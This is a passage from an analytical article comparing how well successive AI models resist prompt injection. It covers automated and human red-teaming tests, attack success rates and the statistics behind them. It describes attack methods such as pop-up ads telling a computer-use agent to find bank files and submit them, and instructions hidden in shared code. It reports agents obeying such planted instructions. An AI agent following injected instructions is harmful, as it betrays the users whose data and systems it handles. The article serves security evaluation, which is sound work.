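| One attack of each kind | 133 | 24.4 | 5.2 |
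| The same, with failures rewritten | 529 | 42.9 | 6.2 |
| Rewriting the fixed attack only | 601 | 68.2 | 6.2 |

On Qwen, a tester using the fixed attack would have underestimated the model's weakness by a factor of four to seven. Part of that gap comes from having more attempts, because the first pass through the catalogue more than doubled the rate before any rewriting. In the last two rows, rewriting one strong attack broke far more scenarios than refining attacks of every kind, which shows the value of choosing where to search.

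The adaptive attacks did little better than the fixed attack against Haiku, breaking 6 of the 97 scenarios rather than 4, a difference that could be chance. Anthropic's training may protect against new attacks as well as familiar ones, or Qwen3.6-35B, which wrote the attacks for both targets, may have been too weak an attacker. Three rival attackers did no better against Haiku, which makes the first explanation more plausible, but no human red-teamers took part. Damianakis and Psounis also didn't test the strongest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6, because of the cost.

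Their paper points out that success rates don't measure how many different techniques work. One rival attacker, trained beforehand by reinforcement learning, broke 84.1 per cent of the Qwen scenarios, but more than 99 per cent of its successes relied on a claim of authority. The attacker that tried every technique in the catalogue and then rewrote the attacks that failed broke about half as many scenarios, but it succeeded with 31 of the 34 techniques, compared with 21 for its rival. If an update made a model more vulnerable to a technique the rival never used, the rival's score would not show it.

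General searches can miss such weaknesses even in strong models. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google DeepMind test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 attempts by an adaptive attacker in 60 per cent of scenarios. When the attacker was limited to one technique, faking turns in the conversation, the model resisted in only 36 per cent.

### Testing with attackers that respond

Anthropic uses three tests in which the attacker, at some stage, works against a live model and revises its attacks. The tests differ in which model the attacker works against at that stage.

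Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, combines search and reinforcement learning with ideas from human testers. It makes 200 attempts at each scenario. For the coding test in the Opus 4.8 card, Gray Swan trained a new version of Shade against Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models, then ran it against the latest models on the same 40 scenarios. The attacks on Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 were therefore partly transferred from older models, although Anthropic calls the test adaptive.

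This setup is fair for comparing Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8, because the attacker had trained against neither. It is less fair to Sonnet 4.6, which the attacker had trained against, and this may explain some of Opus 4.8's lead over Sonnet 4.6 in coding.

The computer-use test has the advantage of using the same attacker for both models' cards, but it has only 14 scenarios, so each one accounts for 7.1 percentage points of the rate per scenario. When Anthropic switched on safeguards for Opus 4.8 with thinking, that rate rose from 50.0 to 57.1 per cent, although the safeguards should have lowered it. The whole rise came from one scenario in which 1 of 200 attempts happened to succeed. A single lucky attempt has less effect on the rate per attempt, but a scenario in which the attacker often succeeds can still dominate it.

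In the bug bounty, expert red-teamers attacked the new model itself. Anthropic and Gray Swan ran the competition for one week before the release of the Opus 4.8 card, with prizes and 12 scenarios, four each for tool use, coding and browser use. The organisers hid the models' names so that participants couldn't deliberately target a particular company or version. Each person could submit at most one successful attack per scenario and model, which prevented anyone from inflating the score by repeating a single trick.

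The bounty was the most likely of these tests to find a weakness that only Opus 4.8 has, but it didn't include computer use, where the measured decline was largest. A rate from a one-week contest also depends on who takes part and which targets they choose, so results from different contests aren't comparable. Anthropic was still setting up the bounty for Opus 5 when it published that model's card in July.

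The browser test has 129 web environments. As the agent works, the test inserts hostile content into pages that the agent sees in a screenshot or reads as text. Professional red-teamers developed the attacks against Opus 4.7, and each model faces 10 attempts per environment. A program in the environment checks whether the attack achieved its goal. This is safer than asking another model to judge, because attacks can fool such judges too, as Nasr and colleagues warn.

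Anthropic's May card counts only the injections that the model saw. Otherwise, an update that only made a model better at finding its way around websites could look like a loss of resistance. Suppose a tester plants 1,000 injections. A capable agent reaches 900 of them and obeys 90, while a clumsy one gets lost, reaches 400 and obeys 60. The capable agent obeyed a larger share of the injections planted (9 per cent against 6) but a smaller share of those it saw (10 per cent against 15). By July, Anthropic had selected the environments so that the model always sees the attack.

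A similar problem arises when an agent reads the injection, tries to obey it and fails. Damianakis and Psounis estimated a ceiling for their Qwen results by giving the model each attacker's goal as if it were the user's own request and counting how many it could complete. Most studies leave out this step. A more capable successor may complete harmful tasks that its predecessor tried but failed to complete, and its attack success rate would then rise even if it was no more willing to obey.

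This table sets the designs side by side.

| Test | Surfaces | Size | Whom the attackers worked against |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART, as Anthropic used it | Tool use | 19 scenarios | Earlier models |
| Newer Gray Swan benchmark | Tool use, coding, computer use | 28 scenarios, 1,130 attacks | Frontier models of early 2026 |
| Shade, coding (May 2026) | Coding | 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models |
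| Shade, computer use (May 2026) | Computer use | 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each | Same attacker as in the Opus 4.7 card |
| Bug bounty | Tool use, coding, browser use | 12 scenarios, one week | The tested models themselves |
| Browser environments | Browser use | 129 environments, 10 attempts each | Opus 4.7 |

None of these tests predicts how often attacks succeed in everyday use. Anthropic calls its conditions deliberately permissive because Shade can practise on the test scenarios and gets many attempts at each. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the victim has set up the agent, and each failed attempt risks discovery. This matters less when comparing versions, provided both face the same conditions.

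### Faults in comparing two versions

The conditions often differ. An old test may have become too easy, as ART did, because its scenarios and attacks date from earlier, weaker models. When two model versions both score close to zero, a difference between them is mostly noise.

Attacks developed against the older version cause a less obvious distortion. If two equally resistant models have ten weak points each and share six of them, red-teamers who find all ten in the older model will see only six of their attacks work on the newer one, which then appears to have improved by 40 per cent. The browser test has this bias because its attacks came from work on Opus 4.7, and Anthropic acknowledges that it may miss weaknesses specific to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8's better score on that test is therefore weak evidence of an improvement. A worse score would have been strong evidence of a regression, because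 the test favoured the newer model.

This bias can also affect comparisons between companies. Participants attacked Gemini 3.1 Pro, among other models, when Gray Swan collected material for the 28-scenario benchmark, and Anthropic warns that Gemini's score isn't directly comparable with the others.

A developer may also retrain the attacker between system cards, as Anthropic did for coding. Readers can then compare two model versions only if the developer runs the retrained attacker on the old model, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.7.

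Finally, the settings may differ. For example, the safeguards around Opus 4.8 were different in the May and July browser results. In the bug bounty, Anthropic tested Claude without its usual safeguards, but tested other companies' models as sold, which may have included safeguards. If anything, that probably puts Claude at a disadvantage.

Thinking is harder to correct for because it can make a model either easier or harder to hijack. With thinking on, Opus 4.8 was less than half as easy to hijack in the coding test, but nearly twice as easy in the browser test. The size of the effect also varies from model to model. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found a slight benefit for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and almost none for o3-mini. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed their attacks on Kimi K2, 30 per cent succeeded with thinking and 35 per cent without. They had switched thinking off for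 most models in their competition, while Anthropic ran the bug bounty with a high level of it. Somebody who compared an old result without thinking to a new one with it could mistake the effect of thinking for a regression, or miss a real regression.

### What zero successes can prove

A test that finds no successful attacks does not prove that none exist. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported an attack success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios with auto mode, Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards, switched on. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios when the model used thinking and in 15 when it did not.

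When a test finds no breaks, a simple calculation gives the highest break rate consistent with that result. If an attacker has probability p of breaking an environment within 10 attempts, the probability of seeing no breaks in n independent environments is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would make this probability less than 5 per cent. The largest value not ruled out satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and for large n it is close to 3/n. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

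If a system has no failures in the 129 environments of Anthropic's test, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/129, or 2.3 per cent. A system that an attacker could break in one of every 43 environments would have about a 5 per cent chance of passing the test without a failure.

The limit has to be calculated from the 129 environments rather than the 1,290 attempts, because ten attempts in the same environment are not ten independent tests. A model's weaknesses tend to be concentrated in particular scenarios, and if the environments leave out the kind of page where it is weak, more attempts in each won't reveal it. Using the number of attempts would wrongly lower the limit to 0.23 per cent (3/1,290).

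The 2.3 per cent also applies only to environments and attacks like those in the test. The red-teamers had developed their attacks against Opus 4.7, and an attacker who could study Opus 5 and auto mode directly might do better. The computer-use results are limited even more by the number of scenarios, which is only 14. If a future model withstood every attempt in all of them, the true share of scenarios in which it could be hijacked might still be as high as 19 per cent.

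## What got worse between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8?

Without safeguards, Opus 4.8 was easier to hijack than Opus 4.7 on three of the four surfaces Anthropic tests. Resistance fell most in computer use. In coding, single attempts succeeded more often against Opus 4.8, but an attacker with 200 attempts did about equally well against both models. In tool use, the increase in successful attacks was small enough that noise might explain it. Opus 4.8 did better in browser use, although red-teamers had developed the attacks in that test against Opus 4.7.

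The table gives attack success rates. The "per attempt" rows show the percentage of all attempts that succeeded, and the other rows show the percentage of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The table includes Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older and less capable model, because Anthropic says Opus 4.8's resistance is between that of Opus 4.7 and that of Sonnet 4.6.

| Test, without safeguards | Opus 4.7, thinking on | Opus 4.8, thinking on | Sonnet 4.6, thinking on | Opus 4.7, thinking off | Opus 4.8, thinking off | Sonnet 4.6, thinking off |
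|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, within 100 attempts | 6.0 | 9.6 | 15.9 | 4.8 | 14.4 | 20.7 |
| Coding, per attempt | 2.34 | 7.03 | 12.71 | 10.43 | 17.44 | 45.26 |
| Coding, within 200 attempts | 60.0 | 57.5 | 90.0 | 92.5 | 95.0 | 100 |
| Computer use, per attempt | 0.46 | 7.14 | 12.0 | 0.39 | 6.21 | 14.4 |
| Computer use, within 200 attempts | 7.14 | 50.0 | 42.9 | 21.43 | 64.3 | 64.3 |
| Browser use, per attempt | 40.0 | 31.5 | 50.7 | 41.1 | 17.8 | 47.3 |
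| Browser use, within 10 attempts | 78.3 | 62.8 | 76.0 | 74.2 | 46.5 | 76.7 |

The coding and computer-use figures for the two older models exactly match those in Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* (2026), published six weeks earlier. Fresh runs of thousands of attempts would almost certainly have produced slightly different figures, so Anthropic probably reused its April results and ran new tests only on Opus 4.8. If the test software changed between the two rounds, some of the difference between the models could come from that change.

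The May card warns against comparing its coding results with those in earlier cards because the attacker is new. The match also indicates that the April card already contains results from that attacker, so the warning must refer to cards before April's.

### From 13 successful attacks to 200

Anthropic publishes its computer-use results as percentages, from which the number of successful attacks can be calculated. The test consists of 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios, or 2,800 in all. With thinking on, 0.46 per cent of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.7, which means 13 attempts (12 would round to 0.43 per cent and 14 to 0.50). Attacks succeeded in 7.14 per cent of scenarios, or one in 14, so all 13 successes came in the same scenario.

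For Opus 4.8, 200 of 2,800 attempts succeeded (7.14 per cent), and the 50.0 per cent figure for scenarios is seven of 14. The 7.14 per cent figure appears twice in the results by coincidence, because 200 in 2,800 equals 1 in 14.

| Inferred counts, computer use without safeguards | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes in 2,800 attempts, thinking on | 13 | 200 | about 336 |
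| Scenarios hijacked, of 14, thinking on | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Successes in 2,800 attempts, thinking off | 11 | 174 | about 403 |
| Scenarios hijacked, of 14, thinking off | 3 | 9 | 9 |

The April card supports these counts. In it, Anthropic reports that attacks on Opus 4.7 succeeded slightly more often when safeguards were on. The difference was 4 extra successes in 2,800 attempts with thinking and 3 without. The published percentages imply the same differences, with successes rising from 13 to 17 with thinking and from 11 to 14 without.

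With thinking on, attacks succeeded against Opus 4.7 in only one scenario, where 6.5 per cent of attempts worked. Against Opus 4.8, they succeeded in seven of the 14 scenarios, where 200 of 1,400 attempts worked, an average of 14 per cent. None of the 1,400 attempts in the other seven scenarios succeeded.

Anthropic hasn't published results for individual scenarios, so it's unknown how evenly the 200 successes were spread across the seven hijacked scenarios. Each could have had about 29. At the other extreme, six could have had one success each and the seventh 194, in which case nearly all of the fifteenfold rise would come from one scenario that Opus 4.8 almost always fails. An even spread would point to a more general weakness. Either way, the number of scenarios hijacked rose from one to seven.

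The increase was similar with thinking off. Successful attacks rose from 11 against Opus 4.7 to 174 against Opus 4.8, and the number of scenarios hijacked rose from three to nine. Opus 4.7's very low rate does not look like luck, because Claude Mythos Preview, the more capable model that Anthropic tested alongside it, had almost the same rates per attempt, 0.43 per cent with thinking and 0.39 per cent without.

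### Could the difference be chance?

Thirteen attempts succeeded against one model and 200 against the other. Chance could not plausibly explain that difference if all 2,800 attempts were independent, but attempts within a scenario are not. It is therefore safer to count scenarios, and there are only 14 for each model.

Fisher's exact test is a standard way to compare such small numbers. Between them, the two models have 28 results with thinking on, of which 8 are hijacks. The test asks how often Opus 4.7 would get no more than one of the eight if they fell at random among the 28 results:

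[C(14,0) × C(14,8) + C(14,1) × C(14,7)] / C(28,8) = 51,051 / 3,108,105 ≈ 0.016,

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Allowing for an equally lopsided result in the other direction doubles this to a p-value of about 0.03. By the usual convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant. With thinking off, when the attacker hijacked three and nine scenarios, it is about 0.054, just on the other side of that line.

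Fisher's test assumes two separate sets of scenarios, whereas both models faced the same 14. A paired test is more appropriate. It ignores the scenarios in which both models resisted or both failed, and looks only at those that separate them. That would normally require the unpublished results for each scenario, but with thinking on there are only two possibilities:

- The scenario that defeated Opus 4.7 also defeated Opus 4.8. Six scenarios then separate the models, all of them to Opus 4.8's disadvantage, and the p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 0.03.
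- Opus 4.8 resisted in that scenario and failed in seven others. Eight scenarios then separate the models, seven against Opus 4.8 and one against Opus 4.7, and the p-value is 2 × 9/256, or about 0.07.

The first seems more likely, since a scenario that defeated the more resistant model is probably difficult. With thinking off, more arrangements are possible, and the p-value could range from 0.03 to 0.15.

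Anthropic could use a paired permutation test to check whether the gap between the two models is distinguishable from chance, but the May card contains no such test. This kind of test can account for how many attempts succeeded in each scenario, not only whether any did. The company reports that it ran one in April on the odd effect of the safeguards and found nothing distinguishable from chance (p of about 0.5). With so few scenarios, even a very clear result would have limits. If seven scenarios changed and all seven went against Opus 4.8, the p-value could not fall below 2 × (1/2)⁷, or about 0.016.

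Another reason for caution is that computer use stands out for having the largest decline of the four surfaces, and the largest of several changes is sometimes a fluke. If nothing had changed on any surface and the four tests were independent, there would still be about an 11 per cent chance (1 − 0.97⁴) of at least one p-value of 0.03 or less.

Opus 4.8 also did worse than Opus 4.7 in other tests. Single attack attempts in coding succeeded more often against it, as did attacks in tool use, and it did worse in the bug bounty. The computer-use regression is therefore probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Attacks hijacked Opus 4.8 in seven of 14 scenarios, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 23 to 77 per cent. The interval for Opus 4.7 is 0.2 to 34 per cent. The true uncertainty may be larger, because these intervals assume that the scenarios are a random sample of the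 attacks a user might meet, and nobody has shown that they are.

Opus 4.8 was also less likely than Opus 4.7 to refuse harmful computer tasks requested by the user, which is misuse rather than prompt injection. Anthropic gave each model 112 such tasks, such as collecting data on people without permission, once with thinking and once without. Opus 4.8 refused in 81.7 per cent of attempts, compared with 89.3 per cent for Opus 4.7 and 84.8 per cent for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 was more willing to start a task without examining what it might be for. In coding, however, it refused malicious requests more often than Opus 4.7 did. The declines in refusing misuse and resisting prompt injection may have different causes, but both appeared when the model used a graphical interface.

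### What the shared attacker had practised on

In the computer-use tests, both models faced the same version of Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker. The comparison would be unfair if Gray Swan had tuned that version on one of them. The April card describes Shade as a strong attacker optimised against Claude, but Anthropic doesn't say which Claude models.

The attacker was most likely developed against Opus 4.6 and earlier Claude models. The attack success rates against Opus 4.6 reported in April, 17.8 per cent per attempt and 78.6 per cent within 200 attempts, are identical to those VentureBeat reported from the Opus 4.6 card in February. The attacker therefore seems to date from February at the latest, about two months before the release of Opus 4.7. It is very unlikely to have been developed against the finished version of Opus 4.7, and certainly not against Opus 4.8.

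If so, the test favoured neither model, but it may have made both, especially Opus 4.7, look more resistant to attack than they are. Shade revises its attacks over the 200 attempts, but it starts from what it learned on models that behaved differently.

The browser tests show how much results can depend on which model the attacks were developed against. For the April card, red-teamers developed attacks against Opus 4.6, and Anthropic tried them on Opus 4.7 in 148 web environments. With thinking on, 0.74 per cent of attempts succeeded. For the May card, red-teamers developed attacks against Opus 4.7 itself, and 40.0 per cent of attempts on that model succeeded.

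The change in environments can't account for most of the increase, though the second set may have been harder to withstand. The attack success rate for Sonnet 4.6, which neither round targeted, went from 30.7 to 50.7 per cent, while the rate for Opus 4.7 rose about fiftyfold. Opus 4.7 had seemed secure in April mostly because the attacks it faced were made for another model. Against attacks made for it, Opus 4.7 did only slightly better than Opus 4.6 had done against attacks made for Opus 4.6, 45.8 per cent of which succeeded.

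Anthropic had said that Opus 4.7 resisted prompt injection better than Opus 4.6, and the commentator thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thought its computer-use results before safeguards looked fantastic. An attacker who studied Opus 4.7 as closely as the browser red-teamers did would probably have succeeded in far more than 0.46 per cent of attempts.

The rise to 7.14 per cent has two possible explanations. Opus 4.8 may be more vulnerable than Opus 4.7 to any well-prepared attacker who works through a graphical interface. Or Opus 4.7 may have been unusually good at resisting a family of older attacks, and Opus 4.8 lost that advantage without becoming more vulnerable to attacks designed for it. The second problem would be narrower, but it would still put users at greater risk, because attackers keep using old methods for as long as they work. Telling the two apart would require developing new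 computer-use attacks against each model separately, and the May card reports no such test.

### Coding and tool use

The coding test consisted of 200 attack attempts on each of 40 scenarios, 8,000 in all. With thinking on, about 187 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.7 and about 562 against Opus 4.8, calculated from the percentages. The number of scenarios with at least one success fell from 24 to 23, but the average in those scenarios rose from about 8 successes per 200 attempts to about 24.

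Suppose someone hides an instruction in a popular piece of shared code, and 1,000 coding agents each read it once. At the test's rates, the instruction would hijack about 23 of them if they ran Opus 4.7 and about 70 if they ran Opus 4.8. Both numbers would probably be lower in real use, but Opus 4.8 would still be the worse choice if the ratio held. However, the update made no measurable difference against an attacker who can keep sending new text to one chosen agent.

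As in computer use, the extra successes may have come from a few scenarios. There were about 375 extra successes, and one scenario can account for at most 200, so at least two scenarios must have become easier to attack, but the exact number is unknown. Still, an average over 40 scenarios is steadier than an average over 14.

With thinking off, the attack success rate per attempt rose from 10.43 per cent for Opus 4.7 to 17.44 per cent for Opus 4.8, and the number of scenarios hijacked rose from 37 to 38 out of 40. The number of scenarios could have risen by at most three, because Opus 4.7 had already been hijacked in the other 37.

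The tool-use result is the weakest evidence of a regression. It comes from ART, the fixed set of old attacks, and Anthropic calls the latest Claude models' results on it noisy. With thinking on, the rise from 6.0 to 9.6 per cent within 100 attempts equals about 0.7 scenarios out of 19. With thinking off, the rise from 4.8 to 14.4 per cent equals about 1.8.

The sources are also inconsistent about which tool-use figures are with thinking and which are without. The May card gives Opus 4.7 a rate of 6.0 per cent with thinking and 4.8 per cent without. A Chinese translation of the April card has the same figures in its chart but swaps them in its text, and its chart swaps the May card's two figures for Sonnet 4.6. The ranking is the same either way, because Opus 4.8's figures, 9.6 and 14.4 per cent, are both worse than either of Opus 4.7's and better than either of Sonnet 4.6's.

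The bug bounty, in which people attacked each model directly, is stronger evidence on tool use and coding. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8's results again fell between those of Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6. Thezvi's review of the May card, *Claude Opus 4.8*, quotes attack success rates of 0.26 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 0.07 per cent for Opus 4.7 without naming the test. The rates may come from the bounty or from single attempts on ART. Either way, attacks succeeded almost four times as often against Opus 4.8, although both rates are very low.

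### Did browser use really improve?

In the browser test with thinking on, 40.0 per cent of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.7 and 31.5 per cent against Opus 4.8. With thinking off, the rate fell from 41.1 to 17.8 per cent. The share of environments in which at least one of ten attempts succeeded also fell. With 129 environments, these differences are too large to be due to chance.

But the attacks were made for Opus 4.7, so some of them would have failed even against an equally vulnerable successor. The comparison therefore requires an estimate of how much the attack success rate would fall for that reason alone.

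Attacks on browser agents carried over to Opus 4.8 far better than they had to Opus 4.7. When Anthropic tried attacks made for Opus 4.6 on Opus 4.7 in April, the success rate with thinking on fell from 45.8 to 0.74 per cent, less than 2 per cent of the older model's rate. When it tried attacks made for Opus 4.7 on Opus 4.8, the rate with thinking on fell only from 40.0 to 31.5 per cent, which is 79 per cent of the older model's rate. With thinking off, the newer model's rate was 43 per cent of the older one's. Two updates are too few to establish what is normal, and Opus 4.8 may resemble Opus 4.7 more closely than Opus 4.7 resembled Opus 4.6. Even so, the drop with thinking on is small given that the test was built to find Opus 4.7's faults.

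The results surprised thezvi because Opus 4.8 did better than Opus 4.7 in browser use but worse in computer use. The origin of the attacks may partly explain this. The browser attacks were made for Opus 4.7, which did badly against them, so Opus 4.8 looked good by comparison. In computer use, Opus 4.7 did very well against an attacker that had probably practised on older models, and this made Opus 4.8 look worse. If Anthropic had swapped the two methods, the results might have diverged the other way, or not at all.

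That is a conjecture, and it doesn't cancel the computer-use regression, where both models were tested against the same attacker under equal conditions. But it does mean the browser figures aren't evidence against a wider decline, because they would fit Opus 4.8 having become somewhat more resistant in the browser, stayed the same, or become slightly less resistant.

### "Between Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6"

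Anthropic sums up the results by placing Opus 4.8 between Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 "across evaluated surfaces". The table at the start of this section has 14 comparisons among the three models, seven with thinking on and seven with it off. Opus 4.8 came between the other two in seven comparisons. It did better than both in five, which were all four browser results and coding within 200 attempts with thinking on. The other two were for computer use within 200 attempts, where Opus 4.8 did worse than Sonnet 4.6 with thinking on (50.0 against 42.9 per cent) and tied with it at 64.3 per cent with thinking off.

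In this test, an attacker who could keep trying hijacked Opus 4.8 in seven scenarios and Sonnet 4.6 in six. The difference of 7.1 percentage points is a single scenario, which is too little to show that either model is easier to hijack.

In computer use, Opus 4.8 falls between Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 in how often a single attack attempt succeeds. Its rate is about 15 times that of Opus 4.7, while the rate for Sonnet 4.6 is only 1.7 times that of Opus 4.8. In percentage points, Opus 4.8 is more than halfway from Opus 4.7 to Sonnet 4.6 with thinking on and a little less than halfway with it off. Anthropic describes the computer-use results as broadly "a similar middle ground" to those in coding, but in coding the rate per attempt rose only threefold from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 with thinking on and by about two-thirds with it off. The number of coding scenarios hijacked barely changed (one fewer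 with thinking on, one more with it off).

In the same sentence of the card, Anthropic also ranks Opus 4.8 ahead of all competing frontier models. It compared Opus 4.8 with other companies' models in the tool-use benchmark and the bug bounty. Its published results for computer use, where Opus 4.8 declined most, cover only Claude models, so they can't show how it ranks against competitors there.

With thinking on and no safeguards, Opus 4.8 was easier to hijack than Opus 4.7 but harder than Opus 4.6. The same attacker hijacked Opus 4.6 in 11 of the 14 computer-use scenarios, Opus 4.7 in one and Opus 4.8 in seven. The May update to Opus 4.8 therefore undid more than half of the improvement from the April update to Opus 4.7.

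## What happened to resistance in other model updates?

At least one model before Opus 4.8 was also easier to hijack than the one it replaced. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did much worse than Sonnet 3.5 in a test that researchers in Singapore published in June 2025. Most other updates with published results left resistance about the same or improved it. The next Opus model, Opus 5, came out within about two months of Opus 4.8 and was roughly as resistant as Opus 4.7 in computer use.

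These comparisons vary in quality. Some testers used the same attacks and scenarios across versions, while some developers compared a new model with the old one without giving figures. Even an unchanged test can make a new model look more resistant than it is if the attackers prepared for an older one, as Opus 4.7's browser results showed.

### Claude Sonnet 3.5 to Sonnet 3.7

In *VPI-Bench*, Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025) built imitations of five services: Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email client. They wrote 306 test cases, each with a malicious instruction visible on the screen. On the shopping, travel and news sites, the instruction appeared in a pop-up advertisement. In the other two, it arrived as a chat message or an email. For example, a user might ask for the cheapest pair of glasses, and the pop-up might tell the agent to find a file of bank details on the computer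 and enter them in a form. The researchers put dummy files on the machine to see what the agent did with them.

Two Claude models were tested as computer-use agents with full access to a machine. The published percentages are consistent with 60 cases on each of the three pop-up sites, 26 for email and 13 for Messenger, with each case run three times. Both models saw the same pages, and the attacks did not rely on knowing the user's request or how the agent worked.

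Cao and colleagues counted an attack as attempted if the agent started the malicious task, and as completed if the agent finished it. Three language models judged each run by majority vote. These verdicts matched human ones 98 per cent of the time on attempts and 95 per cent on completions. The table shows both measures as percentages of all runs.

| Service | Sonnet 3.5, attempted | Sonnet 3.5, completed | Sonnet 3.7, attempted | Sonnet 3.7, completed |
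|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 5.6 | 4.4 | 47.8 | 31.7 |
| Booking.com | 17.8 | 12.2 | 59.4 | 36.7 |
| BBC News | 1.1 | 0 | 19.4 | 16.7 |
| Messenger | 53.9 | 51.3 | 59.0 | 46.2 |
| Email | 46.2 | 44.9 | 38.5 | 37.2 |

On the shopping site, Sonnet 3.7 completed about seven times as many attacks as Sonnet 3.5. Across all five services, the percentages imply that Sonnet 3.5 attempted 101 attacks in 657 runs and completed 85, while Sonnet 3.7 attempted 281 and completed 200.

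The rise occurred because the newer model, Sonnet 3.7, attempted far more attacks than Sonnet 3.5, not because it was better at completing them. It completed 71 per cent of the attacks it attempted, compared with 84 per cent for Sonnet 3.5. Some of Sonnet 3.7's unfinished attempts could also have done harm. For instance, an agent that uploaded a private file but didn't then delete it had not completed the attack.

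Overlooking the pop-ups does not explain why Sonnet 3.5 was safer. On the travel site, it explicitly recognised the attack in 64.4 per cent of runs and tried to carry it out in another 17.8 per cent, so it must have noticed the instruction in at least four runs out of five. Sonnet 3.7 recognised the attack in only 16.7 per cent of runs there.

Resistance declined only on the three sites with pop-ups. On email and Messenger, Sonnet 3.7 completed slightly fewer attacks than Sonnet 3.5, but the samples are small and the results varied a lot between runs. On those two services, Sonnet 3.5 was more vulnerable to malicious messages it saw late in the task, while Sonnet 3.7 was more vulnerable to those it saw at the start. Testing only with malicious emails at the top of the inbox would therefore have made Sonnet 3.7 look worse relative to Sonnet 3.5 than testing only with them at the bottom.

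Cao and colleagues ran both models in Anthropic's own computer-use software, which they say includes a layer of protection outside the model. The figures therefore measure each model together with that layer, and part of the decline could have come from the layer working less well with Sonnet 3.7. The surrounding software can make a large difference. In an open-source browsing framework without that layer, Sonnet 3.7 attempted every attack on the three pop-up sites, though this test used a separate, smaller set of cases.

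The weakness to these pop-ups had mostly disappeared by 2026, as Saban's rerun of them on Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 showed.

### OpenAI's Operator

In January 2025, OpenAI launched Operator, an agent that uses a web browser through screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. Its model was based on GPT-4o. In May, OpenAI replaced that model with one based on o3, a newer reasoning model, but kept the GPT-4o version in the product it sold to programmers.

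For Operator's launch, OpenAI had collected 31 prompt injection scenarios that a program could check, each of which had worked on some earlier version of the model. The *Operator System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the finished model was susceptible in 23 per cent of them, compared with 62 per cent for a model without any protection and 47 per cent for one protected only by a prompt. When OpenAI (2025) ran the same evaluation on the o3 version, the figure was 20 per cent.

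That improvement is too small to mean much, because three percentage points is about one of the 31 scenarios. Neither 20 nor 62 per cent corresponds to a whole number of scenarios, so OpenAI probably averaged several runs, but it gives no margin of error. The safest interpretation is that the update left resistance unchanged.

The test would also probably have missed any weaknesses that were new in o3. OpenAI built the 31 scenarios from the failures of older versions, which ran on GPT-4o, and then changed the underlying model to o3.

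The rates may overstate the danger in both versions, since OpenAI says not every scenario is a real concern. When its staff reviewed the January results by hand, they found only one example that truly worried them, and a separate monitor that watches the screen for injections caught it.

Resistance to jailbreaks changed much more in the same update. On StrongREJECT, a benchmark of common jailbreaks, the o3 version scored 0.97 out of 1. In May, OpenAI reported that the previous version had scored 0.37. In January, however, it had reported 0.37 for ordinary GPT-4o and 0.66 for Operator, on a stricter measure that counts only the most effective jailbreaks. The size of the improvement is therefore unclear, but the new model was good at refusing harmful requests from users. It was still about as easy to hijack with planted instructions as the old one, so a better jailbreak score is a poor guide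 to how well a model resists prompt injection.

### Claude from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.7

When Anthropic updated Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.1 in August 2025, it reported very similar rates on prompt injection for the two models but published no figures. Readers therefore can't tell how small the difference was, or whether the test could have detected a larger one.

Anthropic tested Sonnet 4 and the updated model, Sonnet 4.5, in its browser extension with an automated attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. Without safeguards, the attacks that each model encountered succeeded at the same rate, 13.8 per cent. Each rate is based on 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, so the test could have missed a real difference of up to about two percentage points. The margin is probably wider, because attempts in the same environment tend to succeed or fail together. In the same test, rates were lower for Haiku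 4.5, from Anthropic's smallest line (12.0 per cent), and Opus 4.5 (8.0 per cent).

In computer use, the update from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 made no difference against the stronger version of Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which hijacked each model in 11 of 14 scenarios with thinking on. Opus 4.6 did better than Opus 4.5 against the original version with thinking off, and in coding.

The next update improved resistance much more. With thinking on, the stronger attacker's success rate per attempt fell from the 17.8 per cent that VentureBeat reported for Opus 4.6 to 0.46 per cent for Opus 4.7.

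The improvement is probably real, but its size is doubtful because that attacker had probably practised on Opus 4.6 and earlier models. April's browser test is even less useful for comparing the two models, because red-teamers had designed its attacks for Opus 4.6.

### The models of summer 2026

After Opus 4.8, Anthropic released three more models. Claude Mythos 5, from its most capable line, and the smaller Sonnet 5 both came out in June, followed by Opus 5 in July.

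The Opus 5 card allows a comparison of all four models. In each cell of the table, the first number is the percentage of attempts that succeeded without safeguards, and the number in brackets is how many scenarios had at least one success. The last row instead gives the rate of success within 15 attempts on the 28-scenario benchmark that replaced ART.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 | Sonnet 5 | Opus 5 |
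|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, thinking on (of 40) | 7.03 (23) | 0.45 (8) | 0.31 (7) | 0.56 (13) |
| Coding, thinking off (of 40) | 17.44 (38) | – | 0.29 (6) | 0.41 (8) |
| Computer use, thinking on (of 14) | 7.14 (7) | 0.82 (4) | 2.25 (4) | 0.54 (1) |
| Computer use, thinking off (of 14) | 6.21 (9) | – | 6.04 (7) | 0.39 (1) |
| Browser use, thinking on (of 129) | 31.5 (81) | 29.7 (71) | 0.93 (9) | 3.70 (11) |
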